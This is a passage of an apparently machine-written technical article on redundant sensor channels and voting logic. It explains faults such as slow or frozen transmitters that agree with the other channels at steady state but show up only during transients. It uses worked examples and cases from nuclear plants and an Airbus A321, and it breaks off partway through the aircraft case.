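# Detecting faults in redundant monitoring channels that appear only when conditions change

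## Redundant channels, voting and faults that steady readings do not show

Redundant monitoring means measuring one quantity with several instruments at once and combining their readings by a fixed rule. Nuclear reactors, chemical plants and aircraft rely on it because any single instrument can fail, and its own output may not show the failure. A second instrument provides a reading to compare with the first, and a third lets operation continue when one instrument fails, because the two good readings outnumber the bad one.

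A pressure transmitter that has become slow still gives the right reading while the pressure is steady, so comparing it with the other channels does not reveal the fault. It can match them for years and differ only when the pressure changes, which is usually what the safety system is there to respond to.

### The parts of a redundant system

A channel is one complete path from a sensor to the point where the readings come together. A pressure channel on a steam line includes the tapping in the pipe, the transmitter that turns pressure into an electric current, the cable and the input card. The voter is the rule that turns several channel outputs into one value or decision, for example "shut down if any two of the three channels read above 115 bar". A residual is a difference between two readings, or between a reading and a model's prediction, that should be near zero when nothing is faulty.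 Two transmitters on the same pipe that read 100.0 and 100.1 bar have a residual of 0.1 bar. A comparator raises an alarm, or takes a channel out of the vote, when a residual exceeds a threshold.

A transient is a period when the measured quantity is changing, as when a valve shuts and the pressure behind it climbs. The opposite is steady state. A latent fault is one that no alarm, test or failure has yet revealed. Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018), a consultancy paper on the automatic shutdown systems of process plants, gives the example of a ball valve jammed against its seat, which has no effect until the system orders the valve to close and it fails to do so.

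Usage of "latent fault" varies. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a standard reference for the vocabulary by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, calls a fault dormant while it produces no error and reserves "latent" for an undetected error. By these definitions, the fault in a slow transmitter is dormant at constant pressure, because the reading is correct. A transmitter that has drifted 2 bar unnoticed has produced a latent error. In its broad sense, "latent fault" covers both cases.

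Common-cause failure is the failure of several channels from one shared cause, such as a weak seal in every transmitter of one make. Many sources call it "common-mode failure". It is the main limit on what redundancy can do, because a majority voter accepts a wrong value when most channels are wrong in the same way. Hitt and Mulcare (2001), in *Fault-Tolerant Avionics*, call it the dominant threat in safety-critical applications, ahead of physical hardware faults.

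### Voting, and what each arrangement trades

Shutdown systems mostly use m-out-of-n voting, in which the plant trips (shuts down automatically) when at least m of its n channels signal a trip. Engineers write 2-out-of-3 as 2oo3. Choosing m and n involves a trade-off between dangerous failures, which stop a channel from signalling a trip when one is due, and safe failures, which make it signal a trip when nothing is wrong. A safe failure interrupts production but is noticed at once.

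The wiring makes the trade plain. In the usual fail-safe circuit, current flows while the plant runs, and a switch trips the plant by interrupting it. Contacts that have welded shut are a dangerous failure and a broken wire is a safe one. Put two switches in series and either can break the circuit, which is 1oo2. Put them in parallel and both must open, which is 2oo2. The 2oo3 arrangement gives each of three switches two contacts and places three parallel pairs in series, so that any two switches can trip the plant and no single one can. Kenexis worked through an example with the same device in all four arrangements:

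| Arrangement | Chance of failing on demand | Spurious trip rate | Tolerates one dangerous failure | Tolerates one safe failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1oo1 | 0.033 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ | no | no |
| 1oo2 | 0.0014 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ | yes | no |
| 2oo2 | 0.066 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ | no | yes |
| 2oo3 | 0.0043 | 8.7 × 10⁻⁹ | yes | yes |

Compared with a single device, 1oo2 cuts missed trips by a factor of more than 20 but doubles false trips. 2oo2 doubles missed trips and nearly eliminates false ones. 2oo3 has three times as many missed trips as 1oo2 and three times as many false trips as 2oo2, because it has three pairs of channels that can fail together, while the two-channel systems have only one. It still has far fewer of both than a single device, so plants that need high reliability but cannot tolerate frequent false shutdowns pay for the third channel.

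Let q be the chance that one channel has failed dangerously by the end of the interval between tests. If failures arrive at a constant low rate, the average chance over the interval that the system cannot trip is q/2 for 1oo1, q²/3 for 1oo2, q for 2oo2 and q² for 2oo3. With q = 0.066, these formulas reproduce Kenexis' column almost exactly. The formulas and Kenexis' figures hold only if channels fail independently and each test finds every failed channel, so they do not cover a slow transmitter that passes its test.

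When the system needs a number rather than a trip decision, a voter for three channels commonly selects the median reading, so a single wild reading, however large, never becomes the output.

A voter that works this well hides the loss of a channel along with the bad reading. Avižienis and colleagues warn that such masking can hide a progressive and eventually fatal loss of redundancy, which is why practical systems add comparators. In the arrangement Hitt and Mulcare describe, each comparator subtracts the median from one channel's reading, and the logic marks the channel as faulty only after the difference has exceeded the threshold for a set number of consecutive samples. The median serves as the standard of correctness because the true pressure is unknown and the channels can only be compared with each other.

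### Three transmitters, one of them slow

In one example, a pressure holds at 100 bar, rises by 1 bar a second for 20 seconds, and then holds at 120 bar. Channels A and B respond at once, but B reads 0.1 bar high. Channel C lags by about 5 seconds.

| Moment | A | B | C | Largest difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the rise | 100.0 | 100.1 | 100.0 | 0.1 |
| 10 seconds into the rise | 110.0 | 110.1 | 105.7 | 4.4 |
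| End of the rise | 120.0 | 120.1 | 115.1 | 5.0 |
| 30 seconds after the end | 120.0 | 120.1 | 120.0 | 0.1 |

In the first and last rows the three channels agree to 0.1%, and the only one that looks slightly off is B, which is healthy. During the rise, C reads up to 5 bar low. With the trip set at 115 bar, channel A signals a trip 15 seconds into the rise, and channel C does so almost 5 seconds later. Half a minute after the rise ends, the readings no longer show the fault.

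Something similar happened in American nuclear plants. Between March and October 1987, a series of Rosemount pressure transmitters failed at Millstone Unit 3, a reactor in Connecticut. Rosemount found that the oil that transmits pressure to the sensing element was leaking very slowly from its sealed module. According to *Bulletin 90-01* (1990), a notice from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to all holders of reactor licences, Rosemount had confirmed about 91 such failures by March 1990. The true number may have been higher, because nobody could confirm a leak without destroying the module, and NRC staff knew of more transmitters with the symptoms. *Bulletin 90-01, Supplement 1* (1992) reported about 50 more confirmed cases.

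The kind of failure troubled the regulator more than the number of failures. Operators routinely catch a broken electronic circuit from the channel's readout or at the next periodic test. A leaking transmitter could stay in service undetected, and several could leak at once because they had the same type of glass-to-metal seal. This combination of a latent fault and a common cause raised doubt about whether plants met the rule that they must be able to check each sensor, with high confidence, while the reactor runs.

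Some of the symptoms that NRC listed can appear without a transient. Slow response to plant transients, or an inability to follow them at all, shows only during one, but sustained drift and changes in the small random fluctuations of the signal can both show at constant pressure. Drift could be the earliest symptom, so some leaking transmitters gave warning in steady operation to anyone who followed their readings over months. In the bulletin, NRC claimed only that failure may be difficult to detect during operation "in some cases", and the evidence supports no more than that.

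### Telling the fault from its look-alikes

A brief disagreement between channels has at least three possible explanations, and each calls for a different response.

A transient fault is one that comes and goes. It need not have anything to do with a transient in the measured quantity. Vibration or a burst of radiation corrupts a few samples, but the channel works as well as before once the disturbance passes, so replacing it would achieve nothing.

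A permanent fault can also show only in transients, as in channel C. Hitt and Mulcare distinguish "spontaneous recovery", after which the fault is gone, from "incidental fault remission", in which the fault remains but the circumstances that excited it have ended. They call the event that activates a latent fault a potentiating event. For a slow transmitter, that event is a fast enough change in pressure. Avižienis and colleagues similarly distinguish solid faults, which anyone can reproduce by applying the right input, from elusive faults, which nobody can reproduce reliably. A transmitter's slow response is a solid fault because the transmitter lags whenever the pressure ramps, but it looks elusive to someone who has only the plant's logs, with an unexplained alarm in March and another in October.

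These distinctions matter in practice because automatic systems have to classify what they observe. AP, Babu and John (2025), in *A Correct by Construction Fault Tolerant Voter for Input Selection of a Control System*, set out the rules for an avionics voter and prove by machine that their code obeys them. They define faulty behaviour as transient if it lasts fewer than a set number of consecutive cycles, and permanent otherwise. That is reasonable for a voter, which has only the readings to go on, but it can misclassify a slow channel, which disagrees with the others for about as long as the quantity keeps moving. If the movement is shorter than the limit, the rule labels a permanent fault transient and the count returns to zero. The same happens each time the quantity moves that briefly. HPI's *Dependable Systems Course* (2014), a set of lecture slides, calls the intermittent fault an arbitrary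 concept and describes it as a permanent fault whose activation condition is unknown.

Healthy channels also disagree while conditions are changing if they sample at different moments or sit in different places. If the pressure rises by 1 bar a second and two channels take their samples 0.2 seconds apart, two perfect sensors differ by 0.2 bar. If two thermometers are 10 metres apart on a pipe and water flows at 2 metres a second, they register the arrival of hot water 5 seconds apart. During a long steady rise in temperature, this delay produces the same residual as a sensor with a 5-second lag, so the size of the disagreement is not enough to tell the two apart. An engineer who knows the layout and the sampling schedule can calculate the healthy difference and look for departures from it. Using past records as the baseline is riskier, because a sensor that has been slow since installation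 will look normal.

Healthy channels differ by some amount even at rest, and the tolerance that allows for this can hide real errors. If each sensor may be off by δ in either direction, two good ones may differ by 2δ, so a comparator cannot treat a difference of 2δ as a fault. AP and colleagues show that even larger errors can go undetected. Suppose δ is 0.1 bar, one channel reads 100.3 bar and all the others read 100.1 bar. If the true pressure is 100.2 bar, every channel is within tolerance. If it is 100.0 bar, the odd channel is off by three times the tolerance. The readings are identical in both cases, so comparing them cannot distinguish the two.

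### What agreement is worth

Nuclear plants compare channels as a routine duty. Their mandatory technical specifications, published by the NRC, define a "channel check" as a qualitative assessment of a channel's behaviour during operation, including, where possible, a comparison with independent channels that measure the same quantity. One plant's schedule, also in the NRC files, requires this check of the steam generator pressure channels every shift (about 1,100 times a year at three shifts a day), a functional test every month and a calibration every refuelling cycle.

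Agreement in those checks is evidence that a channel is healthy only under conditions in which a faulty channel would disagree. By Bayes' rule, each passed check multiplies the odds that a channel is faulty by the chance that a faulty channel would pass, divided by the chance that a healthy one would. A passed check is very strong evidence against a dead circuit, because a dead channel almost never passes. At constant pressure, it is no evidence against a lag, because a slow channel passes just as often as a healthy one. The ratio is then 1, so if the odds of a slow channel were 1 to 100 in January, they are still 1 to 100 after 1,100 clean checks. Passing a check during a single fast rise in pressure would lower those odds to about 1 to 2,000 if a slow channel had only a 5% chance of keeping up and a healthy one was almost certain to.

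Aircraft designers faced the same problem. Hitt and Mulcare observe that signals in steady flight may be too small to trip the comparators, so preflight tests trip them deliberately. They add that the longer a fault stays latent, the more likely a second fault is to occur alongside it. If one channel of a 2oo3 system is too slow to help in a fast transient, both of the others must trip, so the system is effectively 2oo2 for that transient. By Kenexis' figures, this raises its chance of failing on demand from 0.0043 to 0.066, about 15-fold, even though all three readings on the panel still agree.

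## Listing the faults that only a change can reveal

Slow response in a transmitter is one of several faults that steady readings cannot reveal. Judging whether a plant's checks would find these faults requires a list of them sorted by mechanism, because the mechanism determines what kind of change exposes the fault. Slow response shows up only during a fast change, while the loss of the top of a sensor's range shows up only during a large change, at any speed. Other faults appear only when something the channel does not measure changes, such as the outside temperature.

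### Slowed response

Many pressure and temperature sensors behave approximately as first-order systems, in which the reading moves towards the true value at a speed proportional to the distance left to cover. Let x be the true value, y the reading and τ the time constant, which is the time the reading takes to cover 63% of a sudden step. Then

τ dy/dt = x − y

When nothing is changing, dy/dt is zero and y equals x for every value of τ, so a constant reading does not show how slow the sensor is.

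Now let the quantity start from zero and rise at a constant rate r, so that x = rt. The solution is

y(t) = r(t − τ + τe^(−t/τ))

The exponential term dies away within a few time constants and leaves y = r(t − τ). The reading then climbs at the right rate but runs τ seconds late, and is rτ too low. Two sensors with time constants τ1 and τ2 end up r(τ2 − τ1) apart. The full expression for the gap, including the start of the ramp, is

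gap(t) = r(τ2 − τ1 + τ1e^(−t/τ1) − τ2e^(−t/τ2))

Suppose a healthy sensor has τ = 0.2 seconds, a degraded one has τ = 4.2 seconds, and the comparator acts when their readings differ by more than 2% of span (the difference between the lowest and highest values the instrument is set to measure).

| Rate of rise, % of span per second | Gap tends to | Gap passes 2% after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2% | never |
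| 0.6 | 2.4% | 7.7 s |
| 1 | 4% | 3.1 s |
| 2 | 8% | 1.4 s |
| 5 | 20% | 0.6 s |

The comparator misses the fault whenever the quantity changes at 0.5% a second or slower, however large the total change. It also misses the fault for any change smaller than about 2.4% of span, even an instantaneous one, because the slow sensor starts to respond before the healthy one reaches the new value.

Unlike the gap, the delay is the same at every rate of change. On a settled ramp, the slow channel reaches a trip setting 4 seconds after the healthy one. At 0.5% a second, the measured quantity gains another 2% of span in those 4 seconds, so the changes that escape the comparator are also the ones in which the delay matters least. At 5% a second it gains 20%, and the comparator acts, but only after the emergency has begun. The comparator can find the fault beforehand only if the plant has already gone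 through a harmless change of about 3%, at roughly 1% a second or faster.

A common physical cause is a partly blocked sensing line, the narrow tube that carries pressure from the pipe to a transmitter mounted away from heat and vibration. Power Magazine's *Pressure-Sensing Line Problems and Solutions* lists the usual causes of blockage as sludge, solidified water-treatment chemicals, a crimped tube or a badly seated valve. A partial blockage normally does not affect the output at constant pressure, because no fluid has to move through the line. When the pressure changes, fluid has to flow into or out of the transmitter to move its sensing element, and the blockage restricts that flow, which slows the response.

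The effect depends on the transmitter's compliance, the volume of fluid it takes in for a given rise in pressure. In laboratory tests that Power Magazine reports, blocking about 65% of the line's diameter lengthened the response time of a Barton transmitter, whose bellows moves appreciably, by almost 200%. The same blockage lengthened the response time of a Rosemount transmitter, whose diaphragm hardly moves, by about 10%. The testers simulated the blockage with a snubber, a fitting that damps pressure pulses, and a real deposit may behave differently. In one power plant, though, response times before and after technicians cleared a line differed by at least a factor of ten. The 21-fold slowing in the worked example is severe but of the same order.

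Air trapped in a liquid-filled line also slows the response, but it can shift the static reading too, so comparing channels under steady conditions might catch it. Shared sensing lines are a worse problem for the comparator, because the most compliant transmitter on a line can make all the others as slow as itself. The gap between channels depends only on τ2 − τ1, so it is zero if every channel has τ = 4.2 seconds. The channels then agree throughout even the fastest transient, and all trip 4 seconds late.

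### Frozen and range-limited channels

A frozen sensor holds its last value whatever the measured quantity does. It is the limiting case of a slow sensor, because the reading given by the ramp formula stays fixed in the limit of infinite τ. At constant pressure it matches the other channels, and it may even look like the best instrument of the set because its reading does not flicker. Noise analysis can use this lack of flicker as a clue.

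When the quantity changes, the gap between a frozen channel and the others equals the full distance the quantity has moved since the sensor froze. The speed of the change hardly matters, because any movement of more than 2% exposes the fault. The gap remains until the quantity returns to the frozen value. A frozen channel is more dangerous than a slow one because it never signals a trip, but there are more chances to detect it during ordinary operation.

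Ice can hold a sensor's reading constant. Power Magazine warns that a frozen sensing line can go unnoticed if the ice traps normal operating pressure in it. Ice has also held aircraft angle-of-attack vanes in place. These small pivoting fins measure the angle at which air meets the wing.

A range-limited channel reads correctly over part of its range and stops responding beyond it. NRC listed an inability to respond over the entire design range among the symptoms of the leaking Rosemount transmitters during calibration. If a process normally sits at 60% of span, the trip is at 80%, and one channel cannot read above 70%, that channel will never signal a trip. It will still follow normal fluctuations around 60% correctly, including fast ones, so it would pass a response-time test that uses a small pressure change.

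The table compares the three faults when the quantity rises from 60% to 80% of span. The gaps are for a rise at 1% a second, measured against a healthy channel with τ = 0.2 seconds.

| Fault | Gap before | Gap at end of rise | Gap 30 s later | Passes 2%, rise at 1% a second | Passes 2%, rise at 0.1% a second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow, τ = 4.2 s | 0 | 4.0% | 0 | after 3.1 s | never |
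| Frozen at 60% | 0 | 19.8% | 20% | after 2.2 s | after 20 s |
| Cannot read above 70% | 0 | 9.8% | 10% | after 12.2 s | after 120 s |

A large but gradual change of load exposes the frozen and range-limited channels but not the slow one. The frozen channel still disagrees with the others after the change, so an engineer who arrives half a minute late can see the fault. The slow channel has caught up by then, and the engineer needs a recording of the rise to see that it lagged.

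### Faults that a new condition creates

Some faults do not affect a measurement until conditions change. Plants in cold climates wrap outdoor sensing lines in heat tracing, a heating cable that keeps the fluid from freezing. If the cable fails in July, the pressure reading stays correct and the channel would still pass a fast pressure test. At the first hard frost, the fluid freezes and the reading stops changing. An electrical check of the cable would find the fault early, but a comparison of pressure readings would not, because the readings are correct until the frost. Cold reaches every outdoor line on the same night, so this is a natural common-cause failure.

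Falling pressure can similarly affect a water-level instrument. Many such instruments compare the water in a vessel with a reference leg, a separate column of water of known height. During an accident, the surroundings may heat up while the pressure drops, until the water in the leg flashes to steam. The instrument then gives a wrong level because it has lost the water it uses as a reference. The transmitter itself is sound, so a bench test would not show the problem.

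### Strong and weak detectability

Control theory formally distinguishes faults that leave a lasting gap from those that leave a passing one. In *Criterions for Detectability and Strong Detectability of Faults in Linear Systems*, Nyberg takes a system with known inputs, unknown disturbances and a fault, and considers every residual computable from the inputs and measurements. A usable residual must stay at zero when there is no fault, whatever the inputs and disturbances are. The fault is detectable if at least one such residual responds to it.

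The transfer function G(s) describes how strongly the fault affects the residual at each frequency. G(0) is the steady gain, the lasting shift in the residual for each unit of constant fault. A fault is strongly detectable if some stable residual has G(0) ≠ 0. If the fault is detectable but every stable residual has G(0) = 0, it is weakly detectable, and a constant fault produces only a short pulse in the residual.

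In one of Nyberg's examples, the residual is the difference between two measurements, and the transfer function from fault to residual is G(s) = s/(s + 3), which is zero at s = 0. If a constant fault of size 1 starts at time zero, the difference jumps to 1 and decays as e^(−3t). Only 5% of it remains after one second, so a comparator that takes no sample during that second has little left to detect. The difference decays because the fault eventually shifts both measurements by the same amount, a third of its own size. They disagree briefly while one responds faster than the other, then agree on a wrong value. Every usable residual for this system is a filtered version of the same difference, so a cleverer calculation would not help.

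Nyberg's theory models a fault as a signal added to the system. A slow sensor does not fit that description, because its fault is a change in τ, with nothing added. For the healthy and degraded sensors above, the difference in readings is

Y2 − Y1 = −4s X / ((1 + 4.2s)(1 + 0.2s))

where X is the measured quantity. The factor s makes the steady gain zero, as in Nyberg's example, but here it multiplies the measured quantity instead of the fault. A constant X produces no lasting difference, and a ramp of rate r produces one of 4r, which agrees with the earlier result.

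The two cases call for different monitoring. A weakly detectable added fault gives one pulse, when it begins, and anyone who misses it will not see another. A sensor that slows down at constant pressure gives no pulse at that moment, but it gives one at every later pressure change. A designer who checks only added faults could wrongly record sensor faults as covered, because a constant bias in one of two sensors permanently shifts their difference and is therefore strongly detectable. A slow sensor leaves that difference at zero until the pressure changes.

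### The Rosemount transmitters

The transmitters that failed at Millstone Unit 3 in 1987 measured the flow of reactor coolant. According to Northeast Utilities' *Report of Substantial Safety Hazard* (1988), the plant had three of them in each of its four coolant loops, and low-flow signals from any two in a loop would trip the reactor. Five failed during the first fuel cycle, all in the dangerous direction, but no loop ever had more than one out of action at a time, so the reactor could always have tripped on low flow.

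NRC's *Information Notice No. 89-42* (1989) dates the five failures to 1986 and 1987. It reports that operators noticed during power operation that the signals were moving away from those of the redundant channels and carried less noise than usual. These five transmitters had therefore deteriorated enough for steady comparison to reveal them without a transient, and they are little guide to how many others were merely slow. The operators put each affected channel into the tripped state, so that a signal from either healthy transmitter in the loop could then trip the reactor, as in 1oo2.

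The common cause took longer to establish. Rosemount told the owner that the failures were random and not a generic problem, although the failed units had similar serial numbers. Northeast Utilities recognised a trend only after the fifth failure and opened a formal hazard evaluation on 24 November 1987. It replaced the failed units and planned monthly response-time tests to check directly for slow response. Rosemount warned its customers in December 1988 and named suspect manufacturing lots the following February. According to NRC, by April 1989 Rosemount was saying that the problem might extend beyond those lots.

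As the oil leaks out of its sealed module, one instrument can develop several of the faults described above. The symptoms that NRC and its earlier notice listed fall into groups according to when somebody could see them:

| When it shows | Symptom |
| --- | --- |
| Steady operation | Sustained drift, about 0.25% or more a month |
| Steady operation | Weaker or lopsided noise in the signal |
| A plant transient | Slow response, or none |
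| Calibration | Slow response to a rising or falling test pressure |
| Calibration | No response over part of the range |
| Calibration | Shift of more than 1% since the last calibration |

At 0.25% a month, drift would take eight months to cross a 2% comparator threshold.

In March 1990 NRC gave plants 120 days to identify the three most susceptible transmitter types, Models 1153 Series B, 1153 Series D and 1154, in safety systems. It asked them to replace units from suspect lots in the reactor protection systems and in the systems that start emergency equipment, and to review past calibration records. It also asked for a continuing surveillance programme to track drift and to check for changes in noise and for sluggishness during calibration. Staff were to review how the transmitters had responded after any planned or unplanned transient. This review lets staff use an ordinary plant upset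 to test every channel exposed to it, without arranging a separate test, provided that the plant records the data finely enough.

Rosemount proposed to select the transmitters that needed this attention by multiplying operating pressure by time in service. NRC accepted the company's diagnostic methods but found too little evidence for the selection rule until an industry survey of installed transmitters supplied it. NRC's *Bulletin No. 90-01, Supplement 1* (1992) confirmed that high operating pressure was the dominant factor in failures, followed by time in service. Transmitters below 60,000 psi-months (pressure in pounds per square inch times months of service) failed more often than those above it. At 2,000 psi, a unit passes that mark after 30 months. Coming from a suspect lot mattered less, and many failures were in lots that nobody had suspected.

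In the supplement, NRC matched the monitoring interval to the risk. It asked plants to replace susceptible transmitters in trip systems that normally operate above 1,500 psi (about 103 bar), or to monitor them monthly. Plants could monitor older units less often if they could justify the longer interval. At 500 psi or less, plants could drop the extra surveillance. NRC also warned that the normal calibration interval might be too long to catch a leak. By 11 July 1989, Rosemount had reduced the stress on the modules and begun pressure-testing them for leaks. Only one failure had been confirmed in units made after that date.

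At a minimum, the supplement required measurements accurate enough to compare with Rosemount's criteria for drift. Plants could therefore look for a fault in dynamic response by tracking drift, a static symptom that usually accompanies it. This is cheap, and it works as long as a leak causes measurable drift before it makes the transmitter respond dangerously slowly. Some leaking transmitters drifted early, which supports that assumption, though not for every unit.

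According to NRC's *Issue 176*, the staff began plant inspections in 1994, met Rosemount periodically until September 1995 and searched the industry's failure database. They found a significant decrease in fill-oil failures since the supplement and resolved the issue without new requirements. That conclusion was probably right, because the decline had a known physical reason. Plants had removed or replaced susceptible units, and the redesigned ones hardly leaked. Without that explanation, a drop in reported failures would be weaker evidence, since the concern was failures that nobody notices.

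### Water level in boiling-water reactors

In the second case the transmitters worked properly, but the water connecting them to the reactor caused the fault. A boiling-water reactor makes steam directly in its pressure vessel, and its protection systems rely on measurements of how much water remains above the fuel. Each level channel has a reference leg, a column of water that a condensing chamber at the top keeps full. If the water stands at height H in the leg and h in the vessel, the transmitter measures a pressure difference of about ρg(H − h), where ρ is the density of water and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The instrument calculates h from this difference, assuming that H is constant. If the water level in the leg drops, the reading is too high by the same amount, which is dangerous because the protection systems act on low water.

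During months at power, gases that do not condense with the steam can dissolve in the water of the leg. High pressure keeps them dissolved, but when the pressure falls, they form bubbles that push water out of the leg. The level reading can therefore be wrong during the events when the level matters most.

Early estimates of the error's size differed widely. NRC's *Information Notice No. 92-54* (1992) gives the owner's upper bound for Millstone Unit 1 as 15 to 20 feet (4.6 to 6.1 metres). A group of reactor owners said the error would not exceed 4 inches (10 centimetres) in a leg installed as the vendor recommended.

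A month later, NRC's *Resolution of the Issues Related to Reactor Vessel Water Level Instrumentation* (1992) accepted continued operation for the time being. Analyses by the owners' group indicated that significant errors would occur only if pressure fell abruptly below 450 psi (about 31 bar), and NRC concluded that the automatic safety systems would have started well before that. The staff also relied on redundancy. Leakage and pipe layout differ from leg to leg, so the legs would hold different amounts of gas. Equal errors were therefore unlikely, and operators would see a mismatch between channels.

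A normal cooldown tested this reasoning on 21 January 1993 at Washington Nuclear Plant Unit 2 (WNP-2), which had been at power for about 140 days. Engineers had set up high-resolution recording to gather data for the owners' group. Swank and Parrish (1993), in *Licensee Event Report No. 93-009-01*, report that channel A showed no disturbance. Channel B jumped repeatedly by about 7 inches (18 centimetres), each time for about a minute. Channel C first rose by 4 inches at a pressure of about 120 psi. Three hours later, as operators started shutdown cooling and the pressure dropped from 20 to 10 psi, channel C's reading became 32 inches (81 centimetres) too high within four minutes and took about two hours to recover. Inspectors found leaking fittings on channel C's leg, which may have helped gas accumulate there, according to the information notice enclosed in a later NRC letter.

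The mismatch that NRC had predicted did appear, but the automatic protection could not use it. If a pipe in the shutdown cooling system cracked, either of two valves was supposed to close on low water and stop the vessel from draining. Each valve needed low-level signals from both of its instruments (2oo2 logic), so one instrument that read too high would block the closure, however clearly it disagreed with the other. For the inboard valve, one instrument shared channel C's reference leg, so the valve might have stayed open until the water was 32 inches below the intended level. The outboard valve depended partly on channel A's leg, which was sound, and partly on a fourth leg, which nobody had recorded, so it is unknown whether that valve would have closed on time.

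Swank and Parrish judged that the event posed no threat to the public. In their analysis of a cracked pipe without automatic isolation, operators would stop the leak with the water still 138 inches (3.5 metres) above the fuel. The owners' group found a worse case for this reactor type. If water drained to the suppression pool, the large reservoir beneath the vessel, and nothing replaced the lost water, the core could reach 1,100 °C in as little as 16 minutes.

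WNP-2 shut down again on 1 May 1993, after only 70 days at power. The largest disturbance on channel C was about 6.5 inches and lasted less than a minute. Swank and Parrish suggested that less gas had collected because the run was shorter. If so, the size of the hidden error depends partly on how long the plant has run steadily, and a channel that has agreed with the others for longer may be less accurate when the pressure falls. Their report adds that technicians may have let gas into the lines when they connected test equipment during earlier surveillance tests. In another incident that NRC describes, a technician opened the wrong valve and let air into a reference leg, which disabled the level instruments of an emergency cooling system until staff refilled and vented the leg.

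NRC's *Bulletin 93-03* (1993) withdrew much of the earlier reassurance. NRC wrote that the WNP-2 event and preliminary results from the owners' test programme had confirmed that the problem was "real and not theoretical" and applied even when pressure fell slowly. It gave plants 15 days to monitor the level instruments more closely during cooldown, restrict work that might drain the vessel and alert operators to misleading readings. It also asked for hardware changes at the next cold shutdown after July 1993. By April 1994, NRC counted 21 of the 36 affected reactors as modified, and the owners of the rest had committed to modifying them.

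## Choosing a voting rule and tracing what it does with slow or frozen channels

The voting rule determines how many slow or frozen channels a system can have before its output is slow or frozen too. The comparison below uses three pressure channels, A, B and C, on a plant that trips at 80% of span. The true pressure starts at 50%, then rises by 1% a second and reaches 80% after 30 seconds. As in the earlier examples, healthy channels have a time constant of 0.2 seconds and slow channels 4.2 seconds. On a long ramp, each channel lags the true pressure by its time constant. A frozen channel stays at 50%. Any comparator flags channels that differ from a reference value by more than 2% of span.

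### Trip voting and median selection

Under 2oo3 trip voting, three healthy channels trip the plant at 30.2 seconds. If C is slow, A and B still trip it at 30.2 seconds. If B and C are both slow, the plant doesn't trip until the second signal arrives at 34.2 seconds, when the pressure is 84.2%. If the pressure rose at 5% a second, it would reach 99% before the trip with the same two slow channels, compared with 81% with healthy ones.

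A frozen channel never signals, so with one frozen channel the plant needs signals from both of the others to trip, and it still trips at 30.2 seconds. With two frozen channels, it never trips. With one slow and one frozen, the trip depends on the slow channel's signal and comes at 34.2 seconds.

An m-out-of-n system trips on time as long as at least m channels are healthy. A 1oo3 system would trip at 30.2 seconds even with two frozen channels, but it would produce more false trips. A 2oo4 system would also trip on time with two frozen channels, because two healthy channels remain.

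The median of three readings reaches 80% as soon as two of them do, so a median voter followed by a single trip setting gives the same trip times as 2oo3 in every case above. The output is more misleading when two channels have frozen at slightly different values. If B froze at 50% and C at 52%, the median follows the healthy channel from 50% to 52% and then stops, so the output appears to respond for about two seconds.

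A comparator that compares each channel with the median correctly flags a single slow channel after 3.1 seconds. With two slow channels, the median is itself a slow reading, so the comparator flags the healthy channel instead, also after 3.1 seconds. With two frozen channels, it flags the healthy channel after 2.2 seconds.

Taking the healthy channel out of the vote at that point does not delay the trip further, because the trip already depended on a slow channel. Putting the flagged channel in the tripped state, as the operators at Millstone did, does not speed up the trip, because the two channels that can then complete it are both slow. The lasting harm is that a technician who trusts the alarm tests or replaces the only good transmitter and leaves the two slow ones in service.

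### Averages and preferred channels

Some voters average all the channels, reject any that lies too far from that average, and then average the rest. A faulty channel pulls the first average towards itself. If one channel reads g below the other two, the average is g/3 below the healthy pair and 2g/3 above the faulty channel. With a 2% threshold, the voter therefore rejects the faulty channel only when g exceeds 3%, which takes 6.0 seconds on the example ramp instead of 3.1. Until then the output is up to 1% low. The output jumps up by 1% when the voter drops the slow channel, and the trip comes at 30.2 seconds.

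With two slow channels, the healthy channel is the one 2g/3 from the average. The voter rejects it after 6.0 seconds, the output drops by 1%, and the trip comes at 34.2 seconds. A plain average with no rejection would have tripped the plant at 32.9 seconds, because on a settled ramp it lags by the average of the three time constants, 2.9 seconds. Rejecting the healthy channel delays the trip by another 1.3 seconds.

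A third approach ranks the channels and uses the preferred one while it remains valid. In the avionics voter built by AP and colleagues, a "prime unit" supplies the output until the voter finds it faulty. This prevents the output from jumping, as it would if the voter constantly switched between sensors with slightly different offsets. When the prime unit shows a new fault, the voter may repeat its last good value for a limited number of cycles and report how old that value is. The limit matters during a transient because a repeated value is a frozen reading.

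A preferred channel's weakness is its dependence on the comparator. If A is preferred and slow, the output is slow until the comparator rejects A at 3.1 seconds. If the pressure rises at 0.5% a second, the gap never exceeds 2%, and the output stays 4.2 seconds late while two healthy channels go unused. If A is healthy and the others are slow, the output is correct at first, but on the faster ramp the comparator soon replaces A with a slow channel.

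The table gives the delay in seconds between the true pressure reaching 80% and the output reaching it.

| Voting rule | One slow, rise at 1% a second | Two slow, rise at 1% a second | One slow, rise at 0.5% a second | Two slow, rise at 0.5% a second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2oo3 or median | 0.2 | 4.2 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| Average after rejecting outliers | 0.2 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Preferred channel A, which is slow | 0.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
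| Preferred channel A, which is healthy | 0.2 | 4.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

At 1% a second, the choice of rule makes no difference to the trip time, because the comparator has time to remove whichever channel is in the minority. At 0.5% a second, the comparator never acts and the rules give different trip times. The 2oo3 and median rules handle a single slow channel without a threshold, which is a good reason to choose them. With one frozen channel, every rule trips 0.2 seconds late at either rate, and with two frozen channels, none trips.

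### The A321 near Pamplona

On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 with 109 people on board lost about 4,000 feet near Pamplona, Spain, after two of its three angle-of-attack vanes froze. The *Interim Report* (2015) from Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, describes the sequence of events.

A wing stalls if its angle of attack becomes too large, so the flight-control computers lower the nose when the measured angle passes a limit called AlphaProt. This limit falls with increasing Mach number, which is the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound. A frozen reading that is below the limit at one Mach number can exceed it at a higher one.

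The A321's voter combined two of the rules above. Each vane fed an air data reference unit (ADR). The computers compared each ADR's angle with the mean of all three and rejected any ADR whose angle was too far from that mean. Unless they had rejected ADR 1 or ADR 2, they used only those two in further calculations.

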